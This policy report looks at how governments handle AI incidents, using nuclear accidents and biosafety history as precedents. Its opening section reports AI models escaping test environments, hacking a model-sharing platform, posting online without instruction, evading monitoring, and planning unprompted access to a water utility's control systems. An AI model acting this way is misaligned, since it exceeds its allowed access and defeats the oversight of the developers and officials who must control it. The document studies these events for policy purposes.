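# How governments and security agencies respond to AI incidents and warning shots

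## Incidents, warning shots and what governments can do about them

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or gains access or takes actions that its developer did not authorise. Governments have only a few years' experience of such events, and most of their habits come from dealing with older technologies such as nuclear reactors, dangerous pathogens and computer networks. At the end of July 2026 the US company OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By 3 August the company had received letters from leaders of a congressional subcommittee and from fifteen state attorneys general. Officials' further options depend on their powers and on whether anyone has a workable proposal ready.

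### The main terms

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, defines incidents more narrowly. In the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an AI incident requires actual harm, direct or indirect, to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is an "AI hazard". A model that gets out of its test environment and damages nothing is therefore a hazard under the OECD's definitions but an incident in the wider sense. The difference matters because a law that requires companies to report incidents covers only events that meet its own definition.

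The events that worry officials most involve frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones available. Often the model is working as an AI agent, pursuing a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for cases where systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that escaped a test and ran unnoticed for a day would meet the first definition but not the second. Some experts consider outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the abilities needed for loss of control in the stricter sense, or that monitoring will catch the behaviour in time.

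A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger visible to the public or to officials. The essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes recent examples of three different kinds:

- **Harm done.** Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Claude, the model made by the US company Anthropic, and OpenAI's ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and electoral authorities. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence.
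- **A near miss.** The security firm Dragos reported in May 2026 that Claude had also carried out most of the technical work in a breach of a large Mexican water utility. Without prompting, it picked out the systems that run the physical equipment and drew up a route to them. The attackers had not set out to reach those systems, and the attempt on them failed.
- **A demonstrated capability.** In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had broken out of its test environment onto the open internet and posted on public web pages without instruction.

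Incidents can still go unnoticed. Anthropic disclosed the Mythos escape in a 244-page technical document, and the details of the Mexican break-ins came from little-known security firms. The essay suggests that the July hack got attention because the developers themselves stressed its importance. This is a guess from a handful of cases, and the July hack was also more serious, since OpenAI's model had found and used a previously unknown software flaw.

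One objection to the term, in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, is that nothing bad happens in a real warning shot, and an event with victims is simply a shot. Usage has since broadened. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, which argues for halting the development of more capable general AI, applies the term to events that often cause harm, though less than existential harm. The second part of the objection is harder to answer. If a warning shot is by definition an event that convinces people of a risk, then it is uninformative to say that warning shots convince people. Defining the term by how visible the danger is mostly avoids this problem, because officials can see a danger clearly and still do nothing.

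### Measures from a letter to a treaty

From mildest to strongest, a government can ask questions, hold an official inquiry, issue guidance, impose a reporting duty, make developers liable for damage, require a licence or ban an activity, take the work into its security services, or bind itself and other states by treaty. These options are ranked by how much choice they leave the developer, but the ranking is rough because a lawsuit can cost a company more than a short ban, and some treaties have no means of enforcement.

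Asking questions is easy and obliges nobody to change anything, though it does create a record. In its August letter, the House subcommittee called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in for a briefing. The attorneys general went a little further and demanded that the company preserve all data relevant to the incident, a usual step before an investigation. Legislators also put questions and demands to the executive branch. In an October 2026 letter, described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, a Democratic and a Republican senator asked for safety standards, independent testing and auditing. They wrote that companies and researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or done other unexpected things.

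An official inquiry can also compel evidence. Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses, and in practice the majority party controls that power. Johnson (2026) reported on 2 December in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats plan to investigate AI firms over the hacks that models carried out during testing.

Guidance describes good practice but carries no penalty for ignoring it, and voluntary pledges are similar. In September 2026, President Donald Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary accord. About six weeks later, the administration had still not said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

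A reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a public authority about an incident within a set time. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives two American examples. California's Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. Both laws also make developers publish and follow a plan for managing the gravest risks.

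Liability makes whoever causes damage pay for it. One argument for it is that alarm alone may not slow developers down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that equals people at nearly all mental work. In the model, a disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally, so the risk of one doesn't affect a developer's choice between leading and following. A warning shot that makes everyone expect a worse disaster therefore doesn't change the incentive to rush, unless it also prompts governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable. This result depends on the assumption that second place is worth almost nothing, which nobody can check in advance.

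A licence rule forbids an activity unless the government permits it, and a ban forbids it outright. The most readily available tool of this kind in the United States is export control, which requires a government licence before goods, software or access to them can go to foreign countries or persons. Export controls can determine whether a company can offer a model at all, because a model on the open internet has foreign users from its first day.

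Taking work into the security services means moving decisions about a technology, and sometimes the research too, to intelligence and defence agencies. International relations scholars use the term "securitisation" for the process by which an issue comes to be accepted as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. The United States has taken some steps in this direction. In June 2026, Trump directed national security agencies to work more closely with AI companies and to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). In October, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), he put his director of national intelligence in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. Its other members include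 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. This arrangement puts coordination under an intelligence chief but leaves the research with the companies.

A treaty is the slowest of these measures, but it is the only one that can cover developers in every country that joins.

### Which body does what

The US and UK governments each split responsibility for AI incidents among bodies that already existed and one small testing centre.

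| Task | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, inquiries, new laws | Congress | Parliament |
| Criminal investigation of hacking | Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | National Crime Agency |
| Electronic spying abroad; protection of secret government networks | National Security Agency (NSA) | GCHQ |
| Cybersecurity help for civilian agencies and infrastructure operators | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | National Cyber Security Centre |
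| Export licences | Commerce Department | Department for Business and Trade |
| Testing of frontier models | Commerce Department's AI testing centre (CAISSI) | AI Security Institute |
| Reporting laws and lawsuits below the national level | The states and their attorneys general | No close counterpart |

The FBI gathers evidence for prosecutions, which works better against a hacker with a motive than for an AI agent that broke in without anyone intending it. The NSA has technical skill that few civilian bodies can match, but no general power to regulate companies. CISA, a civilian agency, mostly gives public cybersecurity advice. Its British counterpart does similar work but is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency.

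The American arrangement looks weakest in the two civilian bodies that would know most about an AI incident, the testing centre and CISA. In November 2025 *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers), a paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security, urged the government to make the testing centre its lead agency on AI risks and to fund it properly. It also recommended that AI companies help rewrite CISA's playbooks for responding to incidents. A year later the centre had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and no permanent head, and it had stopped publishing its research. ABC News reported that the centre's staff had recently been told to answer informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House would soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president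 might bring it more money and attention. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) found that CISA was absent from public discussion of the Super Intelligence Force. Experts told Geller that without CISA the force could struggle to work with the operators of power, water and other essential services.

The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. It does testing and research but cannot order a company to withdraw a model.

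### Policy windows and the release of ChatGPT

Governments leave most of their powers unused most of the time. In a 1984 book, the American political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known explanation of when that changes. He described three streams that run separately. In the first, conditions that people have long tolerated become recognised problems, usually because of a dramatic event or a shocking statistic. In the second, specialists develop proposals, often years before anyone in power wants them. The third is politics, meaning the public mood, elections and which interest groups support what. When a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide, a policy window opens, a short period in which large policy change is possible. Someone still has to connect the three, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They may be ministers, officials,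 campaigners or scientists. The window closes when attention moves on or the politics become unfavourable.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 fits this well. It demonstrated a capability without anything having gone wrong. About 100 million people were using it within two months, and officials who had never thought about language models could try one at their desks. That supplied the problem. Proposals already existed, the most concrete being the draft AI Act that the European Commission had published in April 2021. The politics were also favourable for a time, as thousands of researchers signed open letters about the risks and several governments wanted to be seen leading.

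European legislators then amended the draft AI Act to cover general-purpose models. According to *Regulating AI* (2026), President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order directed federal agencies to oversee AI through regulation, industry guidance and international cooperation. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and others followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and India in February 2026. Britain, the United States and several other countries set up AI safety institutes to test models.

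No binding international agreement on frontier models followed. The Bletchley summit produced a declaration with no enforceable commitments. The closest is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. It binds states that ratify it, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it lets them exclude national security work. Kingdon's scheme may explain why the European Union got further than the summits. The EU already had a bill under consideration and a procedure for passing it. The summits had no draft treaty and no international agency with the expertise to write one, and the countries with the strongest AI industries were competing with each other.

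In Washington, the policy window closed after the 2024 election. The Trump administration began dismantling Biden's AI policies, which it described as barriers to innovation, and proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, which Congress rejected. The American safety institute survived the change of government, under two new names. California and New York passed their reporting laws in late 2025, about three years after ChatGPT and despite White House opposition. This fits poorly with the idea that one event opens one window, since different governments had different windows. It also suggests a limit of Kingdon's account, which is much easier to apply after laws have passed than while an incident is still in the news.

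## Nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl happened long enough ago to show which parts of a government's response last for decades after the policy window closes. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident did almost no harm to anyone's health and led to no treaty, but the United States overhauled its regulation of nuclear power in response. In April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread fallout across Europe. Within five months, governments had agreed on two treaties.

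### The accident at Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor failed. The reactor shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown and must be cooled. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water kept pouring out. A light on the control panel went off when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. A gauge also made them think the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. Part of the core melted over the next few hours.

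The Three Mile Island accident released very little radioactivity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, reports in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the releases had no detectable health effects on workers or the public. Nobody could be sure of that at the time, and the company, the state and the NRC contradicted one another. Two days after the accident, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles of the plant to leave. About 140,000 people left, far more than the advice covered. The Option Space, a newsletter that has compared past disasters as precedents for AI, points to the conflicting statements, the heavy press coverage and the opening, 12 days before the accident, of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and its cover-up.

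### The Kemeny Commission and the regulator

President Jimmy Carter appointed a twelve-member commission, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979. It concluded that the accident would have stayed minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling running, but it did not put most of the blame on them. Their training had not prepared them for a slow leak, and the control room was confusing, with more than a hundred alarms going off in the first minutes. The utility, the reactor's manufacturer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had all assumed that good equipment made a serious accident very unlikely.

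The commission also found that a similar incident had occurred in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a relief valve stuck open and operators cut the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. The warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

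The Kemeny Commission wanted a single administrator in place of the NRC's five commissioners. Carter kept the five and gave the chairman more power. The rules for plants changed much more. The NRC issued no new operating licences for about a year. It then made utilities retrain operators, improve control rooms and prepare emergency plans for the ten miles around each plant. It also began staffing an operations centre around the clock, according to NucNet's *Three Mile Island Led to Sweeping and Permanent Changes*. Ten years later, the NRC reviewed the commission's recommendations again and reported substantial changes and some unfinished work. In the book *Three Mile Island*, one of the agency's historians calls the accident the most important event in fifty years of US nuclear regulation.

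Some critics thought the commission had been too lenient with the nuclear industry. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader complained that the careful wording of Kemeny's report avoided clear answers, and noted that the industry was relieved.

### How the industry came to inspect itself

The Kemeny Commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), although no law required it. Some people now propose INPO as a model for AI companies. Before Three Mile Island, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself", according to industry officials quoted by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says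 the utilities acted because they recognised after the accident that one company's accident would hurt them all. The pro-nuclear writer Jack Devanney adds a financial reason. The federal Price-Anderson Act makes reactor owners share the cost of an accident too large for one plant's own insurance, so each was in effect insuring the others.

The oil spill commission described INPO's inspections as they worked around 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and another week or two writing up and reviewing the results. They watched both people and machines at work, and put the operators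 through simulated emergencies. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to treat safety as box-ticking. It now also monitors performance data between visits and sends a plant written areas for improvement when it finds a large enough gap, according to one of its executives in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and read out every grade. The chief executive of any site with a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant down, and by 2010 no site had received one since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all the conference guests, INPO named only the sites with a 1. The utilities' mutual insurer could also see the grades, and it charged well-run plants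 less. It would probably have stopped covering any company that left INPO, so companies had little choice but to stay, although membership was officially voluntary.

INPO could also afford good inspectors. Its budget was $99 million in 2010, and it paid salaries in line with the industry's, which government agencies usually cannot do.

Peer pressure was slow to work on the worst offender. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, still did not satisfy it. The plant stopped only when the NRC ordered a shutdown. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The episode demonstrated the NRC's power at least as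 much as INPO's, although the oil spill commission treats it as the moment INPO proved its power. INPO had complained for more than two years before the NRC ordered the shutdown, which INPO had no authority to do.

INPO's frankness also depends on secrecy. Outsiders do not see the grades, although INPO does tell the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, though in 1982 the NRC had cut back one type of inspection because INPO was doing something similar. The report did find that about 12 times in two years the NRC had decided against publishing a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. One of these notices concerned faulty settings on relief valves at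 three plants, which the companies knew about but the public did not. The auditors recommended that the NRC publish such notices even when INPO had already warned the industry.

The arrangement has come under strain again. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported that all US utilities with nuclear plants still belonged to INPO, but that several start-ups designing new kinds of reactor were hesitating to join. Of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for such reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Most of the start-ups have never run a reactor or lived through an accident at another company's plant. The NRC also planned to reduce its inspections of power plants, which its chairman justified partly by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture.

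### Whether the American response was worth its cost

The Three Mile Island accident had no detectable health effects, but the rules introduced in response raised the cost of nuclear power, and utilities cancelled many planned reactors between 1980 and 1984. According to The Option Space, the United States approved no new commercial reactors until 2012. Without those reactors, utilities burned more coal, which causes deadly air pollution even when plants run normally. On this argument, a response meant to prevent radiation deaths may have increased deaths from air pollution.

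The timing weakens this argument. Demand for electricity had slowed and interest rates had risen well before the accident in March 1979. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973 and before the accident, but some of those cancellations would have happened anyway. The cost of changing half-built reactors is harder to attribute to demand or interest rates, because many of those changes followed directly from the accident.

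American nuclear plants became safer and more productive. The oil spill commission found that emergency shutdowns had become much rarer and that collective radiation accident rates had fallen to a sixth of their 1980s level. Camacho cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found that its work led to fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive estimated that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum output around 1980 and have produced about 90 per cent since the early 2000s, so the same plants now generate about 50 per cent more electricity. INPO's work explains only part of that increase, because mergers and competition in the electricity market also pushed owners to run their plants better.

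The US record since Three Mile Island suggests that power reactors became safer, but it doesn't rule out that the country was unlucky in 1979. American power reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 500 years by the time of the accident, and have run for more than 4,000 since without a second meltdown. At a rate of one meltdown per 500 years of operation, there should have been about eight more by now. But a rate based on a single accident is very uncertain. If the true risk had always been one meltdown per 4,000 years, there would still have been about a 12 per cent chance of a meltdown in the first 500.

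The NRC's fact sheet, *Three Mile Island Accident*, states that the changes significantly improved safety, but the agency is judging its own work. Devanney credits INPO's experienced plant operators and dismisses the NRC's inspectors as paperwork pushers. Nobody can separate the two effects cleanly, because both sets of changes began within months of each other and covered the same plants. INPO probably paid for itself through higher output alone. It is much less certain that all of the NRC's new rules justified their cost, which depends mostly on one's estimate of how many of the cancelled reactors utilities would otherwise have built.

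### Chernobyl and the Soviet silence

The Three Mile Island accident led to no international rules. Other governments sent observers, asked for the NRC's reports and changed their own training and emergency plans. In 1982 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, launched a service that reviewed a plant's safety at its government's request. The Option Space argues that the accident had revealed American failures that Americans could fix by themselves.

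Early on 26 April 1986, the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant exploded during a safety test. The fire that followed sent radioactive material into the air for about ten days. Soviet authorities waited a day and a half before evacuating the nearest town, and they told the outside world nothing. On 28 April, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than a thousand kilometres away, detected abnormally high radiation and at first suspected a leak at their own plant. Sweden pressed Moscow for an explanation, and that evening Soviet television broadcast a statement a few sentences long. The authorities then claimed that the situation was under control. They did not give a full account until 25 August, at a meeting with the IAEA in Vienna. By then they had moved about 116,000 people out of the area, and another 210,000 were resettled after 1990.

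Much of this silence broke no treaty. No general rule obliged a government to tell its neighbours that radioactive material was coming their way.

### What the two conventions require

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could affect another country's safety. The government responsible for the site must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and any countries in the path of the release of the accident's time, place and nature. It must then promptly share, and keep updating, what it knows about the cause, the size and make-up of the release, the weather and its own protective measures. Every country in the convention must also keep a contact point open at all hours.

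The convention sets no deadline in hours and no level of radiation above which a release must be reported, so the government that had the accident is the first to judge whether it must tell anyone. It may report smaller accidents but does not have to. Three Mile Island would probably not have required a report. The convention's list of facilities covers all reactors, fuel plants and radioactive waste but does not mention nuclear weapons. There are no inspections to detect unreported accidents and no penalties for failing to report them. When they join, states can declare that neither arbitration nor the International Court of Justice will bind them in a dispute. The convention also contains no rules for building or running reactors.

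Under the 1986 *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, a country may request help from any other member or from the IAEA, but does not have to. A country that receives a request must promptly decide and reply, and it may refuse. Members must also tell the IAEA in advance, within the limits of their capabilities, which experts and equipment they could send.

Most of the remaining articles remove reasons to hesitate before asking for or giving help. The country that asks for help directs the work on its own territory, shields foreign helpers from its courts and takes over most claims for damage they cause. It also reimburses the helping country unless that help was offered free. Members can opt out of the articles on immunity and claims, which somewhat weakens the reassurance for helpers. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*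 lists 131 parties, including four international organisations.

### Why agreement took only five months

The IAEA's members adopted both conventions on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states and took effect a month later. For comparison, The Option Space notes that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took nine years to negotiate, and that the 1997 treaty banning landmines took 14 months even with a procedure designed for speed.

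The newsletter gives most of the credit to the IAEA. Governments had founded the agency in 1957, eleven years after an American plan for international control of atomic energy failed, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Soviet membership mattered because, during the Cold War, Moscow might have refused a conference called by Western governments, which might in turn have distrusted one called by Moscow. The agency also employed both nuclear engineers and lawyers who could draft treaties. Among the obvious alternatives, the OECD did not include the Soviet Union, any permanent member could veto Security Council action, and the General Assembly had no nuclear expertise.

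The IAEA could also draw on voluntary guidelines it had published in 1984 and 1985 on emergency assistance and on sharing information about radioactive releases that cross borders. The preamble to the assistance convention mentions some of this work. In Kingdon's terms, the solution was ready before the problem became urgent. Politics helped too, since the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had begun to promote openness and had been badly embarrassed.

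Governments also agreed quickly to notify one another of accidents because this required little of them, since their neighbours' instruments would detect a disaster within days anyway. The International Atomic Energy Agency did not produce a treaty on how safe reactors must be until 1994. That treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, relies on governments reviewing one another's reports and has no inspections or penalties.

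In 1989 reactor operators from East and West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), modeled on INPO. Its members visit one another's plants, pool performance data and share lessons from mishaps. WANO could copy INPO's methods more easily than the outside pressure that supports them. INPO is backed by one national regulator that can close a plant and one insurer that can raise its premiums, while WANO works across dozens of countries whose regulators vary widely in strength.

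### Fukushima and the limits of a severe accident

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut the power to its cooling systems, and the cores of three reactors melted. The accident received the highest rating on the international scale of nuclear events, level 7, which only Chernobyl had received before. The IAEA had 25 more years of experience than at the time of Chernobyl, but the Action Plan on Nuclear Safety that its members adopted that September was not binding.

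Neither a severe accident nor a capable agency is enough to produce a treaty. Fukushima did not lead to one partly because governments had already made the easier agreements after Chernobyl. Japan had a duty to notify and did so, and most of the fallout landed in the Pacific or in Japan, so other governments had less reason to demand new obligations. The harder question of binding safety standards remained. Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require that new plants be designed to prevent lasting contamination outside the site. The United States and Russia were among the governments that opposed the amendment, and in 2015 the members settled for a declaration without legal force.

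Individual countries went much further. Germany decided within months to close all its reactors, and it shut the last one in 2023. According to Camacho, the accident ended what many people had expected to be a revival of nuclear power in the United States.

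## Dangerous biology from the Asilomar meeting to COVID-19

Governments acted on nuclear power after accidents, but scientists in genetic engineering stopped some of their own experiments before anything had gone wrong. The US government then turned these voluntary limits into rules for the laboratories it funded. Fifty years later, the American rules on the riskiest experiments still depend mostly on federal funding, so a company that takes none can ignore most of them.

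### The 1974 pause and the Asilomar meeting

Recombinant DNA is genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was working on joining DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents to other DNA. A colleague worried that the result might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not rule this out, so he held off. By the summer of 1973 other researchers had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked. Scientists at a conference that summer voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy turned to Berg.

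The result was a letter in *Science* with eleven signatories, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). It asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The letter also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to form a committee and write guidelines. The signatories admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

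Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The request was fairly easy to accept because few laboratories could do such work yet and because the signatories wanted only a delay while scientists assessed the hazards.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of the scientists agreed that work on recombinant DNA should resume under safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) proposed matching containment to the estimated risk, using four levels. The lowest level required researchers to wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench, while the highest required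 them to work behind air locks, shower on leaving and treat the waste air. Riskier experiments would also use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. Some experiments would have to wait, including any with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The standards were to start strict and loosen as evidence came in.

### How restraint became a condition of funding

An NIH committee spent most of 1975 turning these principles into detailed rules. The agency's director, Donald Fredrickson, then insisted on a public hearing, which many scientists resented. He issued the guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four grades of laboratory and three grades of bacteria. Only one in 100 million bacteria of the middle grade was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

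By then the voluntary agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists", Fredrickson wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. Campaigners in several towns were also threatening to get the research regulated or banned locally. Fredrickson had a reason to stress the urgency, since he had issued the guidelines before finishing an environmental review and opponents later sued. But he was well placed to know, and his account suggests that the scientists' restraint might not have lasted much beyond two years without official guidelines.

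The guidelines were not law, but the NIH enforced them by threatening to withhold money. This worked because the agency paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA research. Johnson (1982) explained in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, that the guidelines at first bound only research with NIH support. Other federal agencies soon adopted them for the work they funded.

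Laboratories abroad and companies using their own money did not have to follow the guidelines. In January 1977 the Commerce Department offered to process patent applications up to six months faster for inventors who certified that they followed them. It let inventors skip any part that would expose trade secrets. The department's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* justified this exception on the grounds that the law did not reliably keep what a company told the government confidential, and that a company could lose its foreign patents through disclosure. Most companies chose to follow the guidelines, according to Johnson.

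In 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a new law could cover all recombinant DNA research in the country. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills over two years, with proposals ranging from licensing laboratories to halting the research completely. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Several states and towns passed rules of their own.

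The feared hazards did not appear. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and in 1981 it exempted work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80 per cent of studies used. Fredrickson later regretted that too few infection experts had helped write the first version, because such experts knew that strain was unlikely to cause an epidemic. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed in 1981 to make the guidelines voluntary. The committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

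Asilomar is the standard example of scientists governing themselves, but the danger turned out to be small, so nobody learned whether the rules would have contained a serious one. The speed of the response is more impressive, since the NIH had guidelines in place within two years of the letter. Congress passed nothing, but the NIH could act because a funder can change the terms of its grants without a vote. In August 2026 the NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biological hazards and would still be a condition of NIH funding.

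### The bird flu experiments of 2011

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic and which mutations would give early warning of one.

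Both teams had finished their experiments and submitted papers before the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, reviewed the work. In December 2011 the board advised publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government could not order this, but it asked the journals to do it, according to *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

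On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on all research with live H5N1 viruses that could spread between ferrets, but the pause lasted about a year. Unlike the 1974 pause, it began after the most worrying experiments were finished, so it could only delay the next ones.

In a statement reproduced by the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy (2012), the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that the affair could undermine a 2011 agreement under which countries share flu virus samples and expect a share of the benefits, such as vaccines. Withholding the details could give countries with H5N1 outbreaks less reason to send samples, because a few governments would decide who could read the results.

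The board met again at the end of March 2012 to consider revised papers and reversed itself. It unanimously backed full publication of Kawaoka's paper and backed full publication of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Fouchier had made clear that his virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air, and officials had found no practical way to limit the details to people who needed them. The NIH's director and the health secretary agreed in April that both papers should appear in full, as The Scientist reported. Board member Michael Osterholm complained that the NIH had chosen the meeting's agenda and speakers to produce this outcome. The new information could justify the reversal, but the NIH had funded the research and was also running the review.

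The Dutch government used a stronger power than the US government did, telling Fouchier he needed an export licence to send his paper to a journal abroad. It granted the licence in April. The US government instead issued its first general policy on research that could be misused to cause harm. The NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities* dates the policy to 29 March 2012, the day the board's second meeting began. Under the policy, federal agencies had to review their own projects on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, to catch problems before a finished paper reached a journal.

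### Laboratory accidents and the funding pause

In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, disclosed that one of its laboratories had sent out anthrax bacteria that staff wrongly believed were dead. Dozens of people may have been exposed. In July workers found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room on the NIH campus, and some of the virus was still alive. The CDC then admitted that another of its laboratories had accidentally contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1 and shipped it to another agency. Nobody fell ill in any of these incidents.

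On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The pause covered experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. The White House also asked researchers who already had public or private funding to stop such experiments voluntarily. The NIH halted 21 projects and later let 10 of them resume.

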